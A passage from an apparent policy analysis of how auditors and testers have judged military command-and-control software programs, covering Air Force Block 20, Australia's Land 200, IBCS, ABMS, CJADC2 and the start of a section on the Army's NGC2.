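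The Air Force is waiting because Block 20 cannot yet carry out the center's whole mission, so a full test would fail it for functions that nobody has written. That is a fair objection to a pass-or-fail test, but a weak reason not to measure what the software already does, since some crews depend on it. DOT&E proposed a single annual test at a site that has both systems, with the crew using its usual mix of the two.

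The delay looks like a choice because the Air Force was already evaluating the same kind of software, for the same headquarters, one release at a time in the old system, 10.1. During the same fiscal year, it ran integrated tests on 10.1 releases under plans that DOT&E had approved. It judged two of them operationally effective and found one suitable and the other suitable with limitations. However, by 2020 the Air Force had made eight releases of 10.1 without an operational cyber test of any of them.

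Kessel Run's defenders can reply that 10.2 cost hundreds of millions of dollars and never reached an operator, whereas Block 20 is in use in the field. They are right about delivery, but independent testers could not tell whether Block 20 helps crews plan an air campaign better or faster.

Reliability data, which could be collected with little effort, has been missing throughout. In its report for 2016, DOT&E said the Air Force planned to meet a long-standing requirement for this data by building automatic collection into 10.2. After the cancellation, DOT&E was still asking for the data in 2018, and it asked again in 2020 and 2024. A program that releases software continuously should find such records easier to keep than most programs would. The records would also fit DOT&E's current plans in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), where the office proposes to use data from the operational use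 of early releases and to work with companies on building diagnostics into software.

### Australia's Land 200

Australia's Land 200 program began in 2005 to move the army from paper-based command to a digital system. Its first tranche put software, computers and radios into about 2,000 vehicles, according to the Australian defence magazine ADBR. In the second tranche, which the government announced in November 2017, Elbit Systems of Australia was to keep improving the battle management software and Harris was to supply a new radio network, according to Shephard Media's *Australia awards lucrative Land 200 Tranche 2 contract*.

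The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), the counterpart of GAO, audited the program partly because the first tranche had arrived two years late. It examined whether Defence, the Australian department, had bought the software and radios effectively and for good value. Its report, *Modernising Army Command and Control*, sent to Parliament in May 2019, put the expected cost of the first two tranches at nearly A$2 billion and of the third at another A$1 billion to A$2 billion.

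The publicly documented acceptance problem was with the radios. The supplier, by then part of L3Harris, had completed the preliminary and detailed designs, but the network could not achieve system acceptance, the point at which the customer agrees that the delivered system meets the contract. Defence stopped payments in April 2022 and, according to ANAO's *2022–23 Major Projects Report* (2024), required the company to produce an acceptable plan to fix the problems. The payment stop lasted until 9 May 2024 (ANAO, *2023–24 Major Projects Report*, 2024).

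Conventional testing worked in this case. The network had passed its design reviews but did not meet the requirement for a working system. The customer could also still withhold money, an option DOD tends to lose when it fields a system before testing it.

Nobody would have seen trouble coming from the budget. The government approved A$930.0 million for the tranche in 2017, and ANAO's *Project Data Summary Sheet* (2025) lists A$972.7 million, an increase of less than 5 per cent in eight years. The yearly project sheets include Defence's measures of how much capability a project has delivered, but ANAO excludes those measures from its review, so readers must rely on Defence alone to judge whether the system does what the army needs.

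In 2021 the army stopped using Elbit's battle management software. Australian press reports linked the decision to worries about data security, which Elbit rejected. Shephard Media reported that the army has since turned to Systematic, a Danish company and the only bidder for command software in the next phase.

The withdrawal is poor evidence for or against testing, because no public information establishes whether the worry was well founded. If it was, security checks before or during fielding had missed something in software that was already in vehicles across the army. If it was not, the army gave up a working system for reasons that no trial of its functions would have changed.

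### Why IBCS was easier to test

In 2016, IBCS had 32 severe software problems and an air picture full of false tracks, so its software was hardly simpler than the other systems' software. But its mission is bounded, and each attempt to engage an aircraft or missile ends within minutes in a result that observers can agree on. The requirement to run for 72 hours was also numerical and the same for every evaluator.

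Besides making the tests more realistic, the live targets let testers identify false tracks. Testers knew that only one aircraft was in the air, so the other tracks on the screen had to be false. Staff in a working headquarters don't know how many aircraft are really there, so they can mistake false tracks for heavy air traffic.

A stable release seems the hardest condition to reconcile with modern software, but the 2022 test shows that keeping the software unchanged during each test phase may be enough. The Army was developing the IBCS hardware through the conventional pathway and the software through the software pathway, and it changed the software version between phases. DOT&E then planned to judge the integrated defense only on data from the second phase, and to use both phases for suitability. This was a reasoned way to decide how much old evidence still applied after an update. However,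 the changes meant running much of the test again, and the Army had to update its simulations and have them accredited again.

The IBCS program also controlled most of its connections. The kits that join Patriot and Sentinel equipment to the network are part of IBCS, so engineers who found a fault in those connections could fix it. The 10.2 office did not have that control over its 48 applications. In 2016, some of the worst trouble for IBCS came on Link 16, where it had to work with equipment outside the program.

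These advantages shrink as the network grows. The Army plans to add sensors and weapons in increments, and DOT&E has warned that tests will stay credible only if the simulations of each new sensor and weapon are combined with those of IBCS. In February 2023, two months before the decision on full-rate production, DOT&E approved a new test strategy that requires the Army to submit test plans for its updates every year. The strategy also called for a follow-on operational test, starting in the summer of 2024, of the new functions and the fixes for faults known from the previous test.

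## What did the GAO find wrong with the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System?

Testers could judge IBCS clearly, largely because it had a limited mission and its program office controlled most of the connections. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) also began with a limited job, taking over the work of ageing radar aircraft. Within two years the Air Force had expanded it into a network for sensors and weapons in every service, which left no single system to test on a range. GAO's auditors then provided the independent check by examining the plans.

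### From radar aircraft to network

According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), the Air Force began planning ABMS in 2017 to replace the Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS), an aircraft whose crew tracks friendly and enemy aircraft by radar. That year the Air Force also proposed cancelling a planned replacement for the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System (JSTARS), a radar aircraft that tracks targets moving on the ground. Defense Daily reported that the Air Force offered ABMS as the alternative.

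GAO found that the Air Force had never formally documented the change in ABMS's scope. In June 2018 the Air Force raised the concern with Congress that an enemy with modern air defences might shoot down a new JSTARS, and in December it cancelled the replacement. Officials then concluded that no single aircraft could do the job, and in April 2019 they told Congress that ABMS would be a family of systems connecting every sensor to every shooter. That November, ABMS became the Air Force's contribution to JADC2, as CJADC2 was then called.

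The Air Force put a chief architect, Preston Dunlap, in charge of ABMS instead of the usual program manager, and decided against making it a major defense acquisition program. As a result, the law did not automatically require DOT&E to approve an operational test plan for ABMS as a whole, although the requirement might still apply to individual systems within it. Dunlap planned to divide the work into efforts of four to six months, have companies compete for each one, demonstrate the results and give users whatever worked. Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, said the aim was to "inject learning continually into the program", ExecutiveGov reported.

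In the first demonstrations, in December 2019, the Air Force tried 28 technologies and 26 succeeded, according to C4ISRNET's *Top Air Force general defends Advanced Battle Management System from critical report* (2020). One experiment connected an AC-130 gunship to SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

GAO looked more closely at gatewayONE, a project for which the Air Force had awarded contracts worth about $8 million. The project was supposed to let different aircraft and other platforms communicate through government-owned systems. The December exercise transferred some data but did not directly address that purpose. Officials said that these early contracts were meant to show that the new approach was feasible, and that they did not expect to build the results into ABMS. The 26 successes out of 28 are therefore weak evidence of how much of the network existed.

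By then the Air Force had received $172 million for ABMS through fiscal year 2020, and it requested another $302 million for 2021. The Air Force told Breaking Defense that it had itself asked for Congress's apparent cut to the 2020 request, from $186 million to $144 million, to move about $40 million from operational testing to research and development (*GAO Blasts Air Force's All-Domain Battle Management Effort*, 2020). That may have been sensible for a program with nothing ready for an operational test, but it also made the developers' own demonstrations more important as evidence.

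### The four missing elements

Congress told GAO to assess the acquisition strategy for ABMS, but the Air Force didn't have one. The auditors instead examined whether the Air Force had a plan and had settled who could make decisions. From August 2019 to April 2020, they read planning documents, compared them with practices that GAO recommends for acquisitions, and interviewed officials in the Air Force and in DOD's cost office, but they ran no trials.

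GAO found that ABMS had none of the four basic elements of a business case. A business case is evidence that users need a product and that the service can develop and produce it with the resources it has.

First, ABMS lacked firm requirements. The only formal requirements document dated from 2018 and mostly described what it would take to replace AWACS. The Air Force had since divided ABMS into seven categories and 28 development areas, and in January 2020 it gave the GAO draft descriptions of them. One area, cloudONE, was to store and process data at several levels of classification, but the draft didn't specify the amount of storage, number of users or transmission rate. Without such figures, testers would have had no standard for deciding whether cloudONE performed well enough.

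GAO also wanted a plan for having mature technologies ready when the program needed them. Air Force officials replied that they would choose only mature or commercially available technology as they went along. The auditors pointed out that the Air Force could not know whether technologies were mature before deciding which ones it needed. AWACS and JSTARS were due to retire in the 2030s, so a delay to ABMS could leave a gap in radar coverage.

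The Air Force also had no cost estimate for ABMS, and officials said they could not make one while the capabilities, technologies and systems were undecided. GAO's cost-estimating guide recommends estimating from what is known in that situation and revising the figure more often. Air Force Magazine had nonetheless reported in 2019 that the service expected to spend $3.8 billion on ABMS through 2024.

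The last element, an affordability analysis, compares a program's cost with the service's other planned purchases. The Air Force did not intend to do one for ABMS as a whole, reasoning that the organisations managing the separate systems would work out their own costs later. But the 28 projects together could cost more than the service can afford, even if each fits within its own organisation's budget.

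### Who could give orders

The auditors also found that nobody had fully defined the authority of the offices involved. Under an October 2018 memorandum, program executive officers kept all authority over their own programs. November 2019 guidance let the chief architect choose and fund new ABMS projects, which those officers would then carry out. Neither document settled whether the chief architect could redirect a project that an officer had already started with other money.

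GAO gave the example of a data integration project run by the program executive officer for space. The project matched the purpose of cloudONE, and the Air Force had put some ABMS money into it, but no document allowed Dunlap to make the project change its goals or timetable if the ABMS requirements changed. Two other offices had roles in ABMS without defined powers. One was responsible for planning how the Air Force would fight, and the other, set up in December 2019 to coordinate the work, was still hiring staff.

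The chief architect's inability to order changes in other offices' software was potentially more damaging than the missing cost estimate, which could be written in a few months. Without that authority, the architect might never get two systems to exchange data. Lack of control over other offices' applications had already contributed to the failure of the Air Operations Center 10.2 upgrade, and ABMS would depend on far more outside equipment.

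### The programs that came before

GAO listed three earlier programs with related aims. Future Combat Systems was an Army plan for 18 manned and unmanned systems connected by one network. DOD cancelled it in 2011. The Joint Tactical Radio System was meant to give the services a government-owned radio that software could reconfigure. It ran late and over budget, and DOD reduced its scope. DOD cancelled the third, a satellite communications program, in 2009. In all three, important technologies were not mature when the program needed them.

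DOD's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which reviews the services' cost estimates, separately compared ABMS with similar earlier programs. It noted that ABMS would be larger in scope than any of them and called it a high-risk effort. The Air Force had supplied too little detail for the office to conclude that the service would overcome the problems those programs had faced. This judgement deserves some weight because it came from inside DOD and did not rest on GAO's list of elements.

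GAO's own list is weaker evidence because it includes only programs that failed or shrank. It doesn't show how many others started with immature technology and turned out well.

The GAO recommended that the Air Force prepare a technology plan, a cost estimate and an affordability analysis, revise all three regularly, and update Congress on them every quarter. It also recommended a document setting out who could make which decisions. It did not recommend firm requirements, because Congress had already ordered the Air Force to define some of them by June 2020. DOD agreed with all four recommendations.

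### An established yardstick

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) had applied almost the same standard to Future Combat Systems fourteen years before the ABMS review. The 2006 version also counted a sound acquisition strategy as an element. GAO drew the standard from DOD's own acquisition policy and from the practices of successful commercial firms and defence programs.

The Army's program was doing badly in 2006, three years after development began. The Army had agreed on about 11,500 requirements for how the force should work as a whole, but it expected to need roughly 90,000 more for the 18 individual systems. None of the program's 49 critical technologies had reached the maturity that DOD policy recommended for the start of development. The program also depended on 52 others, including the Joint Tactical Radio System. Its cost estimate had risen 76 per cent, to $160.7 billion.

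Army leaders considered GAO's approach risk-averse. They argued that technologies would mature just in time, and that settling on them earlier would leave the force with obsolete equipment. DOD accepted the intent of the recommendations but would not limit its commitment to the program. GAO replied that DOD was judging the program by the program's own milestones, which had made it look acceptable even though it fell far short of DOD policy.

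Future Combat Systems most resembled ABMS in its network. Hardly any of the system's functions could work without the network, and much of what the network needed belonged to other programs. The spending plans were very different, though. The Army expected to spend about 88 per cent of its roughly $30 billion development budget before first demonstrating the whole system. The Air Force had received at most $172 million when it held its first ABMS demonstrations, although these showed separate links and not a complete network. If one of Dunlap's small projects failed, the Air Force could drop it cheaply, which the Army could not do. The 2006 precedent is therefore a good warning about requirements and outside dependencies, but a poorer guide to how much money ABMS was likely to waste.

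### The Air Force's reply

Six days after GAO published the audit, General David Goldfein, the Air Force's chief of staff, criticised it in a call with reporters, according to Air Force Magazine's *Goldfein Says GAO Out of Date, Out of the Secrecy Loop* (2020). He said that the information was old and that the auditors had not attended the December demonstrations. He also said they had seen only a small part of the program because much of it was classified. The Air Force was demonstrating something every four months, he said, and GAO would have to learn how to report on work moving at that pace.

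Marie Mak, the GAO director responsible for the audit, answered each point. She told Air Force Magazine that the review included information up to March 2020, a month before publication. Her staff had not attended the demonstrations but had requested and received information about them. They held the necessary clearances, had taken part in many classified discussions, and had spoken often with Dunlap. None of this had changed the conclusion that ABMS lacked an overall plan.

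The documents contradict the charge that the audit was out of date. In December 2019, the month of the demonstrations, Air Force officials told the auditors that no overall plan existed. In March 2020 the Air Force sent a draft acquisition plan, which GAO took into account. The draft covered contracts and testing but left out the overall capabilities, the cost and the schedule. Goldfein was right that a program with a demonstration every four months will always be ahead of an audit that takes eight months, but another successful demonstration would not have supplied a cost estimate.

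Outsiders cannot fully check the argument about secrecy because it depends on what the classified meetings covered, but two facts count against it. C4ISRNET noted that Goldfein did not directly address the complaint about the missing business case, so he was not claiming that a secret one existed. In its written response to the audit, DOD also agreed with every recommendation and did not mention classified material.

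The objection about method is stronger, because fixing requirements before development starts suits software badly. GAO has since moved towards that view. In June 2025 testimony, it criticised DOD for remaining "deeply entrenched in a traditional linear acquisition structure", and it now recommends an iterative business case that program officials revise as they learn. The Air Force was entitled to leave many of its requirements open in 2020.

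Mak said that GAO had no problem with the iterative approach and wanted only an initial baseline, which the Air Force could then update. "How does one build a house without a blueprint?" she asked. The comparison is too strong, because a network can grow in ways that a house cannot, but a network built in stages still needs a budget and a clear understanding of who has the authority to change the design. All four recommendations were compatible with demonstrations every four months, and three explicitly called for regular revision.

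Some in Congress were also dissatisfied. In March 2020 Senator David Perdue, whose state was to host ABMS, asked for two standard acquisition documents that the program lacked. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress directed the Air Force to define its plans for ABMS, including key technical requirements and cost estimates.

### What the Air Force had delivered by January 2023

GAO returned to the program in October 2021 and published its findings in *Battle Management* (2023). By then the Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to ABMS but had not delivered any new capability. The auditors blamed this partly on changes in plans and management. In November 2020 the Air Force had given ABMS to its Rapid Capabilities Office, which met the recommendation on authority. In September 2022 it moved the program to a new executive office for command, control, communications and battle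 management, the third reorganisation since 2018.

The work had at least become definite enough to audit. The Air Force was running two main efforts, both on ordinary DOD acquisition pathways.

Capability Release 1 was a communications system for the KC-46 refuelling tanker, meant to pass data between F-35 fighters and command systems on the ground. The Air Force estimated that the prototypes would cost $246.6 million through fiscal year 2024. It originally planned to include the F-22 fighter, which cannot share data directly with the F-35, but dropped that requirement, partly because it expected to rely less on the F-22 in future. Technical problems, including trouble with the F-35 data links, had delayed the prototypes by almost a year.

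Capability Release 1 is the best available check on what officials promised in 2020, when they said ABMS would avoid the failures of earlier programs because it would use only mature technology. But the June 2021 acquisition strategy rated the release's critical technologies as immature, and the program was late for technical reasons. The prototype also built on a December 2019 exercise in which the Air Force reported passing data between F-35s and other aircraft. Even on the revised schedule, the first two prototypes were due nearly four years after that exercise. The demonstration may have been genuine, but it did little to show how long a usable product would take.

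The other effort, Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), was software for the people who defend North American airspace at U.S. Northern Command and North American Aerospace Defense Command, which the United States and Canada run jointly. CBC2 was to replace one older command system and combine data from three others so that commanders could make decisions faster. It used the software pathway, and the program office planned the content of releases every quarter after hearing from users of the previous one.

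The Air Force intended to deliver a first operational version of CBC2 in September 2023. Eight months earlier, it had not decided what the version would contain. Program officials said this didn't matter and pointed to three recent releases as proof of progress. GAO found that those releases moved software to a cloud network, tested it for faults and gathered early comments from users, but gave users no new capability.

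Quarterly planning is normal for software, and objecting to it alone would mean applying the wrong rules that Goldfein complained about. But the Air Force's own cost estimators had run into the same problem. They estimated that CBC2 would cost $338.4 million through fiscal year 2025, but warned that it was extremely difficult to estimate what developers could deliver on schedule because nobody had defined the capabilities. Congress therefore had a spending estimate without a clear account of what the money would buy.

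The network supporting both efforts was at an earlier stage. In June 2022, five years after planning for ABMS began and six months behind schedule, the Air Force hired five companies to help define what the network should do and recommend a design.

### How GAO closed its recommendations

In January 2023 GAO counted one of its four recommendations as met and three as partly met. It has since marked all four as implemented on the web page for *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), where it tracks the Air Force's response. The table shows what changed.

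| Element | January 2023 | What GAO accepted later |
|---|---|---|
| Technology plan | Capability Release 1 had no plan to mature its technologies, and CBC2 had not named the ones it needed | A readiness assessment in September 2023 and six more acquisition strategies in September 2024 |
| Cost estimate | Estimates for two efforts, both needing revision | Estimates for all current efforts, supplied in July 2024 |
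| Affordability analysis | Not possible until the Air Force revised its estimates | A July 2025 cost estimate, and an explanation in August 2025 that ABMS funds only work that fits its yearly budget |
| Defined authority | Met | A November 2020 memorandum and a March 2021 briefing |

GAO had solid evidence for closing the first two recommendations. The readiness assessment listed and rated the critical technologies of the initial efforts, as GAO had asked in 2020. For later efforts, the Air Force plans to use the rapid prototyping part of the middle tier of acquisition, which requires it to show that each prototype works in an operational environment before another program takes it over. That standard is clearer than the one the Air Force set for its 2019 demonstrations, and it gives independent testers a specific prototype to examine.

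GAO was less critical about affordability. Air Force officials argued that ABMS was affordable because they would pay only for development that fit the annual budget, and would drop or reorder work as users' priorities changed. Almost any program could meet that test. It protects the Air Force from overspending, but it leaves Congress without an estimate of how much a complete network would cost or how many years it would take at the current rate of spending. In 2020 the auditors had wanted to know whether the Air Force could commit enough money to ABMS in future years, and a promise to stay within each year's budget does not answer that.

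The closure also reflects the change in GAO's thinking, since GAO now recommends an iterative form of the business case that is close to spending in small steps and reassessing after each one. GAO still demands mature technology. The subtitle of its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) says that requiring it "could enable shift to rapid delivery", the same goal that had made the Air Force want to avoid the conventional process.

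By August 2025, ABMS was a portfolio of prototypes and software with cost estimates, written strategies and a budget plan for fiscal year 2026. GAO cited those documents in closing its recommendations, but no measurements of how CBC2 performed with an air defence crew or evidence that crews received it on time in September 2023. The recommendations did not cover those questions, which would require operational testing or records from the units that use the software.

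## Can anyone measure progress toward a joint command network that no single program owns?

The Air Force could eventually give GAO cost estimates and strategies for ABMS because ABMS had a budget and an office in charge. CJADC2, the joint effort to which ABMS contributes, has never had its own program office or baseline. DOD calls it a concept, and a team from the Joint Staff, the services and other DOD offices has coordinated it since January 2020. GAO analysed the team's briefing documents from 2020 to 2024, which described CJADC2 as a "warfighting function" and not a program with fixed cost, schedule and performance benchmarks or a single defined end-state. Auditors normally compare a program with its benchmarks and end-state.

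The original goal of connecting every sensor to every shooter at least gave evaluators something to count. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see that goal as unrealistic and unhelpful. Newer descriptions of the goal, about making better decisions faster, are more sensible but harder to check.

DOD's $1.4 billion request for CJADC2 in fiscal year 2025 was also spread across many organisations. The Air Force wanted more than $1 billion for ABMS alone the following year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Big IT Programs Need ‘Course Correction,’ General Says*. The Army has Project Convergence and the Navy has Project Overmatch. GAO also listed data-sharing projects at eight of the 11 combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run operations in a region or in a field such as transport. The Navy could meet every target for its own project while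 an Army battery still couldn't read a Navy track, and neither service's budget would show the problem.

### What the auditors heard

In January 2023, DOD had not settled which existing systems would contribute to CJADC2, according to the GAO summary reprinted in USNI News' *GAO Report on Emerging Pentagon Battle Management Programs* (2023). A House report had directed DOD to set out the scope, cost and schedule of the effort, and officials were still doing that work.

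The fuller audit ran from December 2022 to April 2025. GAO read classified and unclassified plans and interviewed officials from the Joint Staff, the services, all 11 combatant commands and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the effort with the Joint Staff. GAO concluded that, six years into the effort, the services were pursuing projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals".

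The interviews best support that conclusion. The coordinating team had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, campaign plans and several technical guides, but Air Force officials and some at the combatant commands said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. Officials at several commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. Officials at Indo-Pacific Command, among others, wanted to know which capabilities to prioritize.

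This is good evidence that the plans were not guiding the people they were written for, but much weaker evidence about the network itself, because the auditors did not time any tracks or count any errors. The separate projects might still fit together, although nobody had a reliable way to find out.

The team's October 2024 requirements document was an improvement. It lists 12 functions in four groups: battlefield awareness, planning, directing forces, and working with allies. In GAO's unclassified summary, however, the functions have no thresholds. One is to "maintain persistent tracking of targets across domain and time", but the summary does not specify how many targets or how long a gap in the track is acceptable. DOD had claimed a minimum viable capability for CJADC2 earlier that year, before finishing the list.

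### Obstacles outside the team's control

Some of the obstacles GAO found were technical. The services had bought systems separately, often with proprietary interfaces, and full command and control of a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems. CDAO began work on a shared data layer in 2023, then changed its approach under new leadership. Officials told GAO that DOD would have no single repository or integration layer, and that they now planned to connect data where organisations already hold it.

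Other obstacles were matters of authority. A military department can classify its own data but has no power to arrange transfers between classification levels, and officials blamed this limit for some of the longest delays. One database that matters for cooperation between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States is marked as closed to all foreigners. Intelligence agencies also have their own data standards and security rules.

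Agreements between allies can matter as much as agreements with the United States. Combatant command officials said they cannot put Australia and Japan in the same data-sharing environment unless the two countries have agreed to share data with each other. If the same rule applies to every pair, an environment for the United States and five partners would need 15 agreements, and the United States would be a party to only five of them.

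The leaders of CJADC2 told GAO that solving these problems was beyond their purview. Milestones for separate projects are therefore a poor measure of overall progress, since a software team can finish on time while classification rules still stop the data from moving.

### DOD's reply to GAO

DOD answered in a letter of 13 March 2025, which GAO published with the audit.

| GAO's recommendation | DOD's reply |
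|---|---|
| Create a framework that guides investments and tracks progress toward CJADC2 goals | Partly agreed: the Secretary can do this through capability portfolio management, which reviews related spending across DOD |
| Collect and share lessons from experiments and real operations | Agreed: the coordinating team can do this, although DOD has no central store of lessons for CJADC2 |
| Identify, assess and address the main obstacles | Agreed: portfolio reviews will bring them to senior leaders for decisions |

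DOD held its first portfolio review of CJADC2 in 2024 and planned two more for 2025. GAO accepted that the process, once mature, could largely satisfy its first recommendation, but repeated that DOD needed clear guidance for investments and an accurate way to measure progress. That reservation was justified, because a portfolio review helps officials notice that two commands are paying for similar software but can't show whether either product gets a track to a battery sooner unless somebody has measured it.

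GAO's web page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open. GAO updates the entries only after confirming what an agency has done, so DOD may have taken steps that the page does not yet show.

### Sharing information with allies

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) examined only the line of effort meant to modernise information sharing with partners, one of five in DoD's 2022 implementation plan. The partners in this case were allied armed forces exchanging data up to the Secret level. From July 2024 to May 2025, the evaluators interviewed officials (including staff at three combatant commands), visited the main program office and watched part of a coalition demonstration in North Carolina.

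DOD shares Secret information through many separate networks, each for a particular group of partners, and protects each network at its boundary. The plan was to protect the data directly by tagging each file or track with who may see it and checking every request against the tag, so that one network could serve many partners. The Air Force is building DOD's main system for this, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), which will provide chat, email, file sharing, voice and video.

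The evaluators found progress, but also found that SABRE had no clear standard for when it would be complete or good enough to release. They watched it at the demonstration and still could not determine how far it would support the goal. This is the most direct evidence that missing standards prevent measurement, because the evaluators had access to the staff, the documents and the working system. DOD redacted most of the passage about the demonstration, so outsiders can't judge how well SABRE performed there.

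Program staff said that SABRE was unlikely to have a clearly defined full operational capability because it was a purchase of software and services. Developers may indeed never finish software that they keep updating, but program staff can still define the smallest set of features that is fit for operations, which DOD calls the minimum viable capability release. SABRE's managers were adopting that term by the end of the evaluation.

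DOD also lacked a standard way to assess the risks of networks that rely on tagged data, so commanders were using their own criteria. It had no policy on the tags either. If one command's software uses a tag that another's does not recognise, an ally may lose a track it needs or receive one it should not see, a danger similar to that of the two time fields in the adapter example. The plan's approach may also not have complied with existing rules for sharing information with foreign partners, but redactions hide most of the explanation.

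The Inspector General made three recommendations, and managers agreed with all of them. The Inspector General closed one because DOD had approved a risk assessment framework in March 2025, before the evaluation ended, and planned to revisit it after six months. The other two were still open when the evaluation appeared in July 2025. The Air Force expected to define SABRE's release standards by August, and DOD's Chief Information Officer said that work on tagging standards was under way.

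These recommendations are easier to check than GAO's because each calls for a specific standard or policy from a named official, and a reviewer can see whether that document exists. But a tagging policy could exist for years before allied crews receive tracks any faster.

### What to measure

Counts are the easiest indicators to collect, but program offices can raise most of them without helping a crew. Twenty systems have 190 possible links. Adding ten systems that nobody uses raises the number to 435 without getting orders to any battery sooner.

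Counts of activity have the same weakness. The military article *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (The Watch, 2026) cited exercises, including one with more than 6,000 participants, and companies' product announcements as evidence of "major milestones" in 2025. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reported that CDAO's wider data work covered 800 data sources and about three million users. These figures show the size of an effort but not whether commanders made decisions sooner or more accurately.

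Throughput is closer to what commanders want. U.S. Central Command told GAO that tools from one of DOD's experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. A team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. GAO gave no error rates with these numbers. If 2 per cent of targets were wrong, the team would make about one mistake a day at 55 targets and 100 at 5,000. If an officer needed five minutes to review each target, daily review time would grow from under five hours to about 417 hours.

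A better measure is how quickly and accurately a defined mission thread is completed. Suppose the radar in the air base example detects the cruise missile 120 kilometres away, eight minutes before it arrives, and the battery must receive the order within five minutes to intercept it. New software might cut the average time by a third, from nine minutes to six, but if most runs take about six minutes, the order will usually still arrive too late. Evaluators should therefore report how often a correct order arrives in time, as well as the average.

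They can also divide the five minutes among the steps, so that each program has a limit to meet. The allocation below is invented.

| Step | Time allowed | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|
| Join radar returns into a track | 30 seconds | False or duplicate tracks |
| Compare it with flight plans and intelligence | 120 seconds | Friendly aircraft marked hostile, or the reverse |
| Declare it a target and choose a weapon | 100 seconds | Weapons out of range or out of interceptors |
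| Send the order | 20 seconds | Wrong track number or outdated position |

The steps add up to 270 seconds, with 30 to spare. If the order arrives late, the logs should show which step overran, and the office responsible for that step needs to fix it. The time allotted to each step gives auditors a baseline even though no single program owns the whole thread. Someone still has to be responsible for the overall result, and the combatant commander who would depend on the thread is a natural choice.

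A usable framework would contain perhaps 20 such threads, including several that involve allies. For each one, DOD would record performance before the new software arrived, set a target and a date, list the programs involved, and fix the test conditions, such as the level of jamming and the number of missiles. Independent staff would take the measurements. Officials would also have to decide in advance what happens to the funding of a project that improves no thread, or the framework would be another document that does not change spending.

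Program offices can game these measures too. A crew can rehearse one thread until it is fast, so evaluators should choose threads from the full set without warning. A crew can also save time by skipping the comparison with flight plans, which is why evaluators have to measure time and errors in the same runs. Threads work best for tasks with a clear end, and would be much less useful for judging whether a headquarters plans a long campaign well.

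### The case for separate projects

DOD argues that CJADC2 should grow through what it called, in a letter to GAO, "coherent, decentralized capability delivery". The services and combatant commands have different tasks, and they can learn from experiments and adopt what works without waiting for a central design. Future Combat Systems lends this approach some support, since it had a single program and a single network plan, and DOD cancelled it after years of trouble. A central program would also have to manage changes to hundreds of systems that belong to other offices.

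This is a good argument against one giant acquisition, which GAO never asked for. GAO asked for common guidance and a way to track progress, and the officials it interviewed wanted the guidance to be flexible. Separate teams can build different software and still run the same thread under the same conditions. Decentralisation makes common measurements more necessary, because officials can't pick the best of several competing projects without comparing them.

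The Air & Space Forces Association, an advocacy group, sees a management problem in CJADC2. Its letter to senators, *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* (2026), asked Congress to order a study and contrasted CJADC2 with Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence. Golden Dome has a budget of $175 billion, a deadline at the start of 2029, and one general in charge, who reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. CDAO has many other duties, and since August 2025 its head has reported one level lower, to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A single manager makes it easier to know who is responsible for a missed deadline, but Golden Dome's budget and deadline are still only promises.

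Control over money may matter more than rank. The Washington Times (2026) reported a GAO finding that the research and engineering office cannot certify the military departments' budgets. The official above CDAO therefore can't use budget certification to stop a service from funding a project that ignores the common standards.

DOD has begun to give parts of the network their own owners. *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026) reported that an Air Force-led office has managed the Joint Fires Network, which distributes targeting data to commands and units, since October 2025. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary made the Maven Smart System, a command platform built by Palantir, a program of record. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reported that the budget line for Maven and related software would grow from about $240 million in 2026 to more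 than $2 billion in 2027, with more than $9.6 billion planned in total from 2027 through 2031.

The budget documents include promises of "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. Both would help auditors hold at least this part of CJADC2 to a baseline. But most of the 2027 money is for wider access to Maven, so the number of users will probably rise whether or not the software improves any thread. Officials also told GAO in 2025 that relying on one contractor's AI software during experiments could lock DOD into that supplier.

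Accountability was already unclear by November 2026. DOD had renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its officials' names and posts from the public website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven program. An anonymous source said the director appointed that summer had already left the post.

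## How has the GAO judged the Army's Next Generation Command and Control?

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's replacement for the separate systems its headquarters use to manage artillery fire, logistics and airspace. Unlike CJADC2 as a whole, it has a budget, named managers and a target date, but GAO calls it an "effort" because it consists of several acquisition programs with no single program of record.

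GAO was much less critical of NGC2 in August 2026 than it had been of ABMS six years earlier. The Army had done better than the Air Force on several points, but GAO had also changed its standard.

### Four layers and two prototypes

The Army began with a stopgap called Command and Control Fix (C2 Fix). The war in Ukraine had shown how easily an enemy can find and destroy a large, immobile command post, so the Army assembled 19 mostly commercial products that let a headquarters move quickly and stay connected. One was an antenna lifted by a tethered drone to extend a radio's line of sight. Three divisions and one brigade of a fourth received the equipment. Army officials called C2 Fix a "down payment" on NGC2, which reuses some of the hardware.

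NGC2 has four layers. When a drone operator spots an enemy howitzer, the transport layer (radios and satellite links) carries the report, and the infrastructure layer (servers and cloud computing) stores and processes it. The data layer puts the report into a form that every program can read, and the application layer shows it on the map of the officer who plans artillery fire. Each layer has its own program manager, so if the order to fire arrives late, any of four offices may be responsible.

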